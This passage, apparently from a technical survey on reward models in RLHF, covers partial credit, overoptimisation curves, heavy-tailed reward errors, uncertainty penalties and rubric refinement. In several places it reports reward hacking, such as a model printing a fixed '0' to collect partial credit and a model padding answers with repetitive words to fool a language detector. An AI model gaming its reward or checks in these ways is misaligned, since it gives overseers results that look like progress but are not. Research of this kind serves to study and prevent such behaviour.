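Partial credit sometimes worked better than an all-or-nothing reward. For some pairs of instructions that the policy initially followed at very different rates, it learned to follow both quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. It often failed because it almost never followed both instructions at the start, so the all-or-nothing reward had little to reinforce. Shang and colleagues also cite work by Sun, Cao and colleagues in which starting with partial credit and later switching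 to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found stalling in a different setting. They trained a small network to cross a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time, and a value in between for retreating to a safe square. When retreating earned 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO produced a policy that always retreated within a few updates. RLOO did the same at every value they tried from 0.3 upwards. At 0.2, its policy still reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it stopped retreating. GRPO enlarges differences in reward by dividing by the standard deviation, but this doesn't help once every attempt in a group ends in the same way, because the rewards no longer differ.

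Partial credit works less well in programming tasks than its popularity suggests, though stalling is not always the reason. *Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model received a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without crashing but gave the wrong output. The model learned to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and it solved fewer problems than a model trained without the partial reward. This kind of middling score is harmful because a program that prints "0" is no closer to a solution than one that crashes.

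*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed with rewarding only those that passed every test. Under GRPO, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning for the main model, but the advantage disappeared. The paper made four comparisons across three models. In three of them, the final share of problems solved in one attempt differed by at most 0.3 points between the two rewards, and in the fourth the all-or-nothing reward led by 2.2 points. When each model had 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward led by about 2 points in every comparison. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the pass rate being a poor measure of progress. A brute-force program may pass most tests even though its approach can't be extended to pass them all, while a nearly correct program may fail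 most tests because of one small mistake. The experiment therefore tested a misleading graded reward and is only weak evidence about how an accurate one would perform.

### Fine distinctions can slow learning

A reward model that distinguishes bad, mediocre and excellent responses is more faithful than one that lumps the first two together, but the example shows that training with it can be slower. This can happen even if the mediocre response scores below 0.8. At the start of training, the best response is reinforced more strongly than the mediocre one only if the mediocre one scores below about −0.85, so almost any score that sets the mediocre response clearly above the bad one is enough to reverse the order.

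The harm from a stall depends on the kind of comparison. If the best and the mediocre response have close true rewards, such as 1 and 0.99, the policy takes even longer to move away from the mediocre one, but it loses only 0.01 in reward by staying there. The stall is harmful when the true gap is large, as in a subtle comparison, and the reward model gives the flawed response a middling score because its prediction about the flaw is uncertain.

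A very low score is also most likely to backfire as a remedy in subtle comparisons, because the two responses tend to be similar. A valid proof and a copy with one bad step share nearly all their text, so a change that makes one more likely will probably make the other more likely too. In the linear softmax model, the push on each response spreads to others in proportion to the overlap between their features. If half of each push in the example carried over between the best and mediocre responses, the best response's initial push under the true rewards would rise from 0.016 to 0.158, and nearly all of that would come from the push on the mediocre response.

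Shang and colleagues prove that the stall disappears when the overlap is high enough and the features meet some further conditions. Scoring the mediocre response as bad then prevents the policy from ever concentrating on the best one, because each update against the mediocre response also holds the best one back. If raising one response instead lowers the other, the mediocre response delays training for longer than in the original example, and for some starting policies the policy never concentrates on the best response.

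The theory therefore supports giving low scores to mediocre responses of a different type from the best ones, such as a vague summary the policy tends to write where a worked solution is needed, but not deliberately giving low scores to flawed responses that closely resemble good ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the policy generalises between responses, which can't be determined from a dataset of comparisons.

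### The cost of scoring acceptable answers as bad

A policy trained for a short time may do better with the true rewards. After 5 units of time in the example, training on the true rewards has raised the policy's average true reward from −0.62 to 0.59, while training on the wrong score has raised it only to −0.60. The wrong score overtakes the true rewards after nearly 40 units. Developers who use the wrong score and stop before then would get a policy that mostly writes bad responses, when the true rewards would have produced one that mostly writes acceptable ones.

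Scoring mediocre responses as low as bad ones can speed up training, but it never helps best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. Four samples from the starting policy don't include the best response 96% of the time, so the choice is usually between mediocre and bad responses. Selecting by the true rewards gives an average reward of 0.11. A reward model that scores both kinds of response −1 can only choose between them at random, which lowers the average to −0.57.

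Low scores for acceptable answers can also teach a policy the wrong behavior. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. This delayed learning but did not prevent it, because a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and an OLMo model learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive words. If a checker rejected every answer in a subject, the policy would have nothing to learn from, and its performance in that subject would at best stay level. Less extreme versions of this error are common. *TinyV* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject many correct mathematical answers, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

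When people disagree about a comparison, a "mediocre" response may be one that suits fewer people. In the earlier example, the blunt reply to the nervous speaker is better for 40% of people. Scoring it as bad might bring the policy to the warm reply sooner, but only by removing what those people wanted. Similarly, "I don't know" is less useful than a correct answer but much better than a confident mistake. A reward that scores it like a mistake encourages guessing.

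Developers can often avoid this trade-off by keeping the scores faithful and changing how training uses them. Arora and colleagues replaced the expected reward with

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)),

where c is the value of the fallback, such as retreating or declining to answer. This keeps the order of success, fallback and error. The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P, so the rarer success becomes, the more weight each success gets, and the policy can still move away from the fallback when it dominates. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to play Minesweeper, counting a game that avoided every mine without clearing the board as a fallback. With c = 0.5, it won 77% of games and hit a mine in 6%, compared with 67% and 17% for a version trained with no credit for the fallback. RLOO with the same fallback value won no games at all.

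*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) also leaves the reward unchanged. It weights each update by the response's advantage multiplied by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, so a rare response that does well counts for more. In the maze, Arora and colleagues' objective reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than a method of this kind. But their objective needs every outcome to be classed as a success, a fallback or an error. A reward model for open-ended responses gives only a score, so developers would have to choose the cut-offs between these classes.

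## Does accuracy on the best responses matter most under strong optimisation?

As training continues, the policy generates more of the responses that the reward model scores highest. This usually improves the policy at first, but with enough training the true reward can start to fall. Researchers often explain this overoptimisation with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

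### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall with their gold reward model and fitted a curve to it for each method of optimisation. If D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

best-of-n: D × (a − b × D),

reinforcement learning: D × (a − b × log D).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger a means a greater benefit from optimisation, and a larger b means an earlier decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at D = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at D = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

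Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, so it wouldn't happen by accident. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, since each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

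Larger reward models had a smaller b under both methods. Under reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

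In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Their formula also gives an estimate of what developers gain by refreshing the reward model. If they cover the distance D in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

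k × (D/k) × (a − b × log(D/k)) = D × (a − b × log D + b × log k).

Four rounds would therefore add 1.39 × b × D to the gain from a single round. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to D. The team did not test this prediction with repeated rounds.

### Independent noise does not cause a decline

The earlier model, in which a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, can explain only part of these curves. In that model, the fixed share of each gain in score that is real is

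d = variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise).

Noise of this kind can lower the coefficient *a* in Gao and colleagues' formulas, but it can't explain *b*, because it never makes the true reward fall.

The exact relation between accuracy and d stated earlier follows from Wen and colleagues' assumptions, though they do not give it. For two randomly chosen responses, the gap in true reward and the gap in score are jointly normal with correlation √d. They therefore have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π, which is the pairwise accuracy.

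For any n, best-of-n sampling with such a reward model achieves √d of the gain that a perfect one would give. At 75% accuracy, where d is 0.5, that is 71%. In the earlier best-of-2 example, with one right and one wrong answer, the same accuracy gave only half the possible gain. Normally distributed noise loses less of the gain because most of the pairs it misranks are close in quality.

For the same reason, accuracy is lower among the best responses. If overall accuracy is 75%, this model correctly ranks a little over 60% of pairs when both responses come from the top tenth. Low accuracy among the best responses therefore doesn't prove that a reward model will cause overoptimisation.

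### A small average error can still be costly

Fluri and colleagues (2024), whom Wen and colleagues cite, state a more serious problem in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret." For example, suppose ordinary responses have a true reward and a score of 0, but one kind of response, which the starting policy writes once in a million times, has a true reward of −3 and a score of 3. The mean squared error over the starting policy's responses is only 0.000036.

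With β = 1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective raises the bad response's probability to about one in 50,000, which does almost no harm. With β = 0.2, it raises the probability to 77%, and the average true reward falls to −2.3. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but the smaller β lets the policy move far enough from the reference policy for the error to matter.

That second policy has a KL divergence of about 10 from the starting policy, the same as best-of-60,000. But a batch of 60,000 samples would contain the bad response only 6% of the time, so best-of-n would seldom select it. Policies with equal KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in their exposure to a reward model's errors, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods.

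### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is meant to stop the policy from moving far enough to exploit rare errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy could write responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If one response in 100,000 instead had an error above a million, the average score would rise just as much, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

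In the limit, the score can grow without bound while the policy hardly changes, so the true reward is no better than at the start. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls, provided that the true reward has no upper limit.

The theorem shows that such bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training need not find them. They also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They then searched for unusually high-scoring text. A policy that wrote their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but would raise the average score by only about 0.02. A better search might find more extreme cases.

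Light tails don't explain why gold scores declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those reward models depended on response quality. OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Perfect scores for the best responses are not enough

Kwa and colleagues give an example of dependent errors that bears on whether accuracy on the best responses is enough. True rewards follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses correctly when their true reward is above 1 or below −1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the rest. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, and the best 16% of responses all get the correct score.

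Keeping only responses that score above 1 gives an average true reward of 0.74. Keeping only those that score above 4 lowers it to 0.32, whereas a perfect reward model would give 4.2. Almost all the responses above 4 are middling ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average returns to 0 as the threshold rises. With these numbers, it instead climbs slowly back towards 1 but no higher, so the optimisation still fails to find the best responses.

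The reward model in this example scores excellent responses correctly, but it also gives excellent scores to some worse responses. Under strong optimisation, a reward model's accuracy matters most among the responses it scores highest, which may not be the best ones.

### How β changes which errors matter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out how much errors at different score levels affect the trained policy. They measure a response's true reward by its percentile among the starting policy's responses, so true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model may put the responses in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is then

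∫ t(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du,

where u runs from 0 to 1 and t(u) is the true reward of a response that scores u. The weight e^(u/β) grows exponentially with the score. With β = 0.2, the trained policy writes responses from the top-scoring tenth 40% of the time, and with β = 0.02 it does so 99% of the time. The KL divergence depends only on β, so reward models with different errors can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy.

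The table shows the formula's results for five reward models. The KL divergences in the column headings are close to those of best-of-4, best-of-50 and best-of-1,000.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate, β = 0.2 (KL 0.65) | Win rate, β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) | Win rate, β = 0.001 (KL 5.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80.7% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Worst tenth in reverse order | 99% | 80.7% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
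| Best tenth in reverse order | 99% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Best tenth right, all others in reverse order | 19% | 49.3% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 96% | 75.9% | 59.0% | 0.9% |

Reversing the best tenth of responses has almost no effect under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation it lowers the win rate by up to 10 percentage points. The win rate peaks at about 92.5% when β is near 0.037, then falls as optimisation gets stronger, which is mild overoptimisation. Reversing the worst tenth lowers accuracy just as much but has no visible effect on the win rates in the table.

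The fourth reward model ranks only 19% of pairs correctly. It doesn't improve the policy at all when β is 0.2, but it is nearly as good as the perfect reward model when β is 0.02, so pairwise accuracy would be a misleading guide here. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude from cases like this that ranking the best responses correctly is enough for a reward model to guide training well.

That conclusion holds only if the reward model doesn't give the highest scores to bad responses. In the last row, a 96% accurate reward model ruins the policy under strong optimisation because it scores some of the worst responses highest. Misranking responses within the best tenth is much less harmful, since even the worst of them is better than 90% of the starting policy's responses.

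The theorem also assumes that two equally good responses always get the same score. Real reward models don't work this way, and Kwa and colleagues' example violates the assumption. The formula still holds if t(u) is redefined as the average true reward of all responses that score u. The weights still grow exponentially with the score, but ranking the best responses correctly is no longer enough, because worse responses may get the same scores.

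Percentiles also don't show how much better one response is than another. Suppose the policy writes proofs, and the best 20% are all valid and equally good. Reversing the order of the best tenth then does no harm. If only the best 1% are valid, the same reversal at β = 0.001 lowers the share of valid proofs from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The win rate falls from 99.9% to 90.1% in both cases. Accuracy at the top is therefore most valuable when the top responses differ greatly in quality but the difference is hard to detect.

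### Rubrics from pairs of great responses

Training a reward model on excellent responses is hard when the policy seldom writes them, because developers have to get them from other models. Zhang and colleagues tried this with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model for medical questions. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs, and the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base against the reward model with GRPO. Pairs written by the policy itself led to a 26.8% win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, while pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro led to 22.4%. Training on both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by experts.

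The team therefore used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria with weights. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked each response against it. The reward was

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added or changed criteria to separate them. In one example, two responses both diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and made other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

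The experiment compared pairs of "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with pairs of "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some rubrics went through four rounds of refinement, each based on the two responses with the highest scores so far. For the "diverse" version, the responses came from 16 different models. These are the trained policies' win rates against Qwen3-8B:

| Rubric | Selected general prompts | LMArena prompts | Medicine | Finance |
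|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

One great pair beat one good pair in all four columns, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Most of these comparisons used 1,000 test prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 3 points, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single difference. The larger gains came with four pairs, but the team didn't test four good pairs, so those gains may come partly from additional refinement rather than the quality of the responses.

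Measurements of rubric accuracy partly fit the theory. Refining rubrics on a great pair instead of a good one raised accuracy from 42.2% to 45.8% on pairs written by Qwen3-8B, which represented the high-reward region, but lowered it from 67.9% to 66.7% on pairs from the weaker base model. Ties count as errors, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than chance. But the diverse rubrics that produced the best policies were slightly less accurate than the rubrics from four great pairs on the Qwen3-8B pairs (47.9% against 49.2%), and slightly more accurate on the base model's pairs.

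GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that disagreements between rubric writer and judge wouldn't obscure the effect of the response pairs. But a rubric that captured GPT-4.1's peculiar tastes would also raise the win rates. HealthBench is a more independent check, and scores there rose from 0.291 with one good pair to 0.316 with one great pair and 0.351 with four diverse pairs. Scores also rose on a finance benchmark with expert rubrics.

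In longer runs on medicine and finance, policies trained on the original rubrics or on those refined with one pair peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained on the iteratively refined rubrics also declined, but much later. The experiment therefore supports using strong responses to refine a reward, though it is less clear why this works. It also provides little evidence about disputed comparisons, because the general prompts were selected to have an objectively better response and excluded creative writing.

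### Best-of-n and the spread of wrong answers

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the highest of n scores is roughly

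mean + standard deviation × √(2 log n).

With two samples, best-of-n improves on a single sample if the reward model ranks a correct response above an incorrect one more than half the time. Under the normal assumption, this means that correct responses have the higher mean. As n grows, the standard deviations matter more. If incorrect responses have the larger one, their highest score eventually overtakes that of the correct responses, at roughly

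n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose correct responses score 1 point higher on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation for incorrect responses then makes a large difference to the result:

| Standard deviation, incorrect responses | Pairwise accuracy | Wrong answers overtake at about |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76% | Never |
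| 1.25 | 73% | n = 3,000 |
| 1.50 | 71% | n = 7 |

The three reward models would have similar accuracy on a benchmark, but the third would be a poor choice for best-of-100. The formula leaves out how often the policy answers correctly, so it gives only the rough scale at which the decline begins.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics and programming problems. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. In one comparison, correct responses had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in 89% of cases. The scores of incorrect responses often had a larger variance, perhaps because there are many more ways to be wrong. Best-of-n accuracy rose with n in some settings and levelled off or fell in others.

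The theory can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. The method fits two normal curves to the scores, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct responses, and estimates when more samples will start to reduce accuracy, without knowing which responses are correct. With a reward model that was especially prone to overoptimisation, it used fewer samples than ordinary best-of-n and was more accurate on the problems where accuracy would otherwise have fallen. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more samples kept helping, and it can go wrong if incorrect responses have the higher mean.

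These results qualify the concern about heavy tails, because extreme scores help best-of-n if they mostly belong to correct responses. You therefore can't tell from the overall spread of scores whether a reward model is dangerous.

### Which test pairs predict the policy

If the best responses matter more as optimisation grows stronger, accuracy on them should better predict the results of strong optimisation. Wen and colleagues tested something close to this by sorting several responses to each prompt by gold score and measuring accuracy on pairs from different parts of the ranking. PPO results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of a top-ranked and a middle-ranked response, while best-of-n results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of a middle-ranked and a lower-ranked one. They attribute the difference to PPO pushing the policy further.

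This explanation fits PPO better than best-of-n. Their best-of-n experiments chose the highest-scoring of 1,280 samples, which should depend heavily on errors on the top responses. The result may instead reflect how their ten reward models were made, since they differed only in their share of randomly flipped labels. Accuracy on pairs of middle-ranked and lower-ranked responses may have measured that overall noise more reliably. Such pairs could therefore be the best for distinguishing these reward models even if errors on other pairs do more harm.

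### When errors on rare responses start to matter

The importance of the highest scores is compatible with the earlier finding that errors on responses the policy almost never writes are harmless in short runs, because the two concern different amounts of training.

The KL divergence limits how common a rare response can become. If the starting policy writes some kind of response with probability p, a trained policy can write it with probability q only if its KL divergence is at least

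q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If a kind of response starts with a probability of one in a million, training can raise that probability to at most 1.2% at a KL divergence of 0.1, about 6% at 0.65, and 50% at 6.2. These are worst cases, in which all the divergence comes from making that kind of response more likely. Ordinary training spreads the divergence over many changes, so the probability is usually far lower.

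Training also has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. If the policy didn't change, a run of 100,000 samples would probably never include a kind of response that occurs once in a million samples. But the policy can approach a rare response through more common ones. At first it may never write answers that are 20 paragraphs too long, but it does write answers that are one paragraph too long. If the reward model scores those higher, the next round of samples will include longer ones. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate the same problem. Longer answers may really be better across the reward model's training data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

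The starting policy writes responses from its best tenth one time in ten, so as optimisation increases, errors among them can matter well before errors on one-in-a-million responses do. For a short run or best-of-4, accuracy across the policy's ordinary responses is still informative. For a long run or best-of-n with a large n, developers learn more by having careful labellers judge the highest-scoring responses, and by repeating the check as the policy changes. Ensembles and uncertainty penalties can help find suspicious high scores, but only if the reward model shows uncertainty about them.

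## Does a policy trained on richer rewards come out better?

Policy-gradient methods need one number for each response, so developers have to reduce a distribution of scores, ratings of separate qualities or a written critique to a single score before training a policy on it. How they do this determines how much of the extra information can affect the policy.

### Reducing a richer reward to one number

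Suppose a reward model gives five scores to each of two responses. Response A gets 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and response B gets 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both average 2.0, but B's scores are ten times as spread out. The last column shows the factor by which policy training would multiply the starting odds of A over B if β were 1.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Odds of A over B multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
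| Mean | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Mean − 0.4 × standard deviation | 1.94 | 1.43 | 1.7 |
| Second-lowest score | 1.90 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Lowest score | 1.80 | 0.00 | 6.0 |

Taking the mean discards the spread of the scores, so training treats the two responses alike. The other rules favour A, and the choice between them matters more as β falls. With β = 0.1, the lowest-score rule would multiply the odds of A by about 66 million.

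Each of the cautious rules also has a drawback. The lowest score depends on a single draw and tends to fall as the number of draws rises. The second-lowest score, a rough low quantile, would stay at 1.00 even if B's worst score dropped from 0 to −10. The variance penalty applies to unusually good scores as well as bad ones. If B's best score rose from 4 to 6, its mean would rise to 2.4, but its variance would rise from 2.0 to 4.24, and the penalised score would fall from 1.00 to 0.28.

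Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula:

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the reward model's distribution for the response and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. When β is very large, the result is the mean, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. The first two terms of its expansion are

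mean − variance / (2β),

which is the variance penalty. This is exact for a normal distribution, but it can be a poor approximation for other distributions when β is small. For response B, the full formula gives 1.16 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, while the two-term version gives 1.00 and −8.00. The last value is far below any score the reward model gave. A developer who uses a variance penalty with a small β therefore can't assume that it behaves like mild caution.

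The formula also has an optimistic version, which omits the two minus signs. At β = 1, this version gives B 2.84 and ranks B above A. The mathematics doesn't determine whether a policy should avoid uncertain responses or seek them out.

Separate quality scores are usually combined into a weighted sum, so the total doesn't show which quality earned the points. Pairwise verdicts are harder to convert into a reward for each response. Wang, Wang and colleagues use a tournament that eliminates a response after two losses. For eight responses, this takes 14 or 15 comparisons, against 28 for every possible pair, but it gives only a rough order. Unless the reward model can output a tie, the tournament also produces winners and losers when all eight responses are equally good, and GRPO would give those arbitrary differences the same overall weight as real ones.

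### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Early tests of uncertainty penalties used several ordinary reward models instead of one that outputs a distribution. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and in some experiments the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

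In best-of-n sampling with small reward models, all three rules beat the average result from using the reward models individually. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the averaging rule, but not under either cautious rule, even at n = 12,500.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss in the final gold score. Preventing it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered that score considerably.

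The average and the cautious rules use the same reward models and training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the spread, or how much the five estimates differ. Averaging the estimates already helped in best-of-n without using the spread. Using the spread added the most benefit when labels were noisy or PPO moved the policy far from its starting point.

This evidence covers only one kind of uncertainty. Five reward models trained with different seeds will differ where the data are thin or noisy, but not where they have all learned the same mistake. If every model overrates a long response by 3 points, the average, the lowest score and the penalised score will also be 3 points too high. Like other experiments with a single gold reward model, this one also had no disputed comparisons.

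A wide spread in an ensemble's scores also does not reliably identify the pairs most worth labelling. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next and did no better than choosing at random.

Later methods estimate the uncertainty with less computation or use it more selectively. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose representation inside the reward model lies far from those of the supervised policy's responses. Even if the reward model's final layer can be only slightly wrong about ordinary responses, it can still be very wrong about unusual ones, so the penalty allows for the worst such error. This method needs only one reward model with one score per response, so developers can train cautiously without a richer output.

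Penalizing uncertainty can also fail to help. Suppose three responses score 3.0, 1.2 and −1.2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the baseline is their average, 1.0. If the errors are normally distributed, the first response is above the baseline with 98% probability and the third is below it with 99% probability, but the second is above it with only 58% probability, little better than chance. Because all three are equally uncertain, a penalty lowers their scores and the baseline by the same amount and leaves every advantage unchanged, so training still reinforces the second response.

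*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces SignCert-PO, a method that focuses on whether the reward model gets the sign of each response's advantage right. In tests with a gold reward model, it had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of several alternatives including Coste and colleagues' variance penalty. This fits the earlier finding that a misranking often does no harm if both responses stay on the correct side of the average.

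GRPO can enlarge small, unreliable gaps between reward scores, so it is a natural place to use uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each score a range using conformal prediction, which uses held-out labels to find how wide the range must be to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. It then reweights GRPO's advantages using this uncertainty, and reports less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three preference datasets. The ranges are reliable for responses like the held-out ones, but training moves the policy away from those.

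*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to a disagreement-aware reward because it discounts rewards both when the reward model is uncertain and when human preferences are. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but that result comes from GridWorld, a family of simple grid-based environments, not a language model. The method also treats a response that people disagree about like one the reward model is unsure about. That may be sensible for avoiding accidents, but it teaches a policy little about which group's preference to follow.

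### A distribution that PPO never used

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues trained a policy with DRM, the reward model that samples its scores from a learned distribution. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and ran PPO for one pass over about 63,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They used GPT-4.1 to judge the results on Arena-Hard v2 and MT-Bench.

| Reward model used in PPO | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
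|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| DRM | 2.0 | 74.8 |

DRM came first on both, but the policy received no information about the spread of DRM's scores, because the team drew 32 scores for each of 19 qualities and averaged them all into one number. The table therefore compares three ways of producing a single score.

DRM is built on a frozen copy of FsfairX, a single-score model, and trained on another 569,000 rated responses. The extra data could explain its lead of 0.7 and 1.2 points over FsfairX. The comparison with ArmoRM, which DRM beats by 1.0 and 3.3 points, is better controlled because ArmoRM was trained on the same ratings and started from the same model. But ArmoRM sets its weights for each prompt, while DRM weights all the qualities equally, so the two models differ in how they combine the qualities as well as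 in how they predict them.

The judge, GPT-4.1, may have favoured both of these models. Roughly 240,000 of the ratings came from UltraFeedback, whose ratings GPT-4 generated. A policy trained to match GPT-4's preferences might well score highly with GPT-4.1 too. That can't explain DRM's lead over ArmoRM, but it could have contributed to DRM's lead over FsfairX.

The differences are also small. Arena-Hard v2 has 750 prompts, so 0.7 points corresponds to about five prompts. Wang, He and colleagues report one score per policy, with no margin of error. DRM's lead over FsfairX could easily be due to chance.

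DRM scored 56.5% on RewardBench 2 with one draw per response and 65.6% with 32, so a single draw would have been a noisy training signal. With the draws run in parallel, DRM takes about 1.6 times as long as FsfairX to score a response.

The spread would be easy to use in PPO, since the same 32 draws give a standard deviation. Wang, He and colleagues tested their penalty for spread only in best-of-n selection, where it helped very little. PPO might benefit more, as it did in Coste and colleagues' experiments, because PPO can move the policy to responses the reward model has not learned to score.

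### Policies trained by judges that give reasons

Two tests come closer to changing one thing at a time. In both, researchers trained two generative reward models the same way, except that one also earned reward for matching the reasons human annotators had written.

Wang, Wang and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter reward models to train DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B with GRPO for 100 steps on prompts from HelpSteer3. Four language models then compared the two resulting policies on Arena-Hard v2.

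| Judge | Reasons and verdict wins | Verdict only wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 6.6% |
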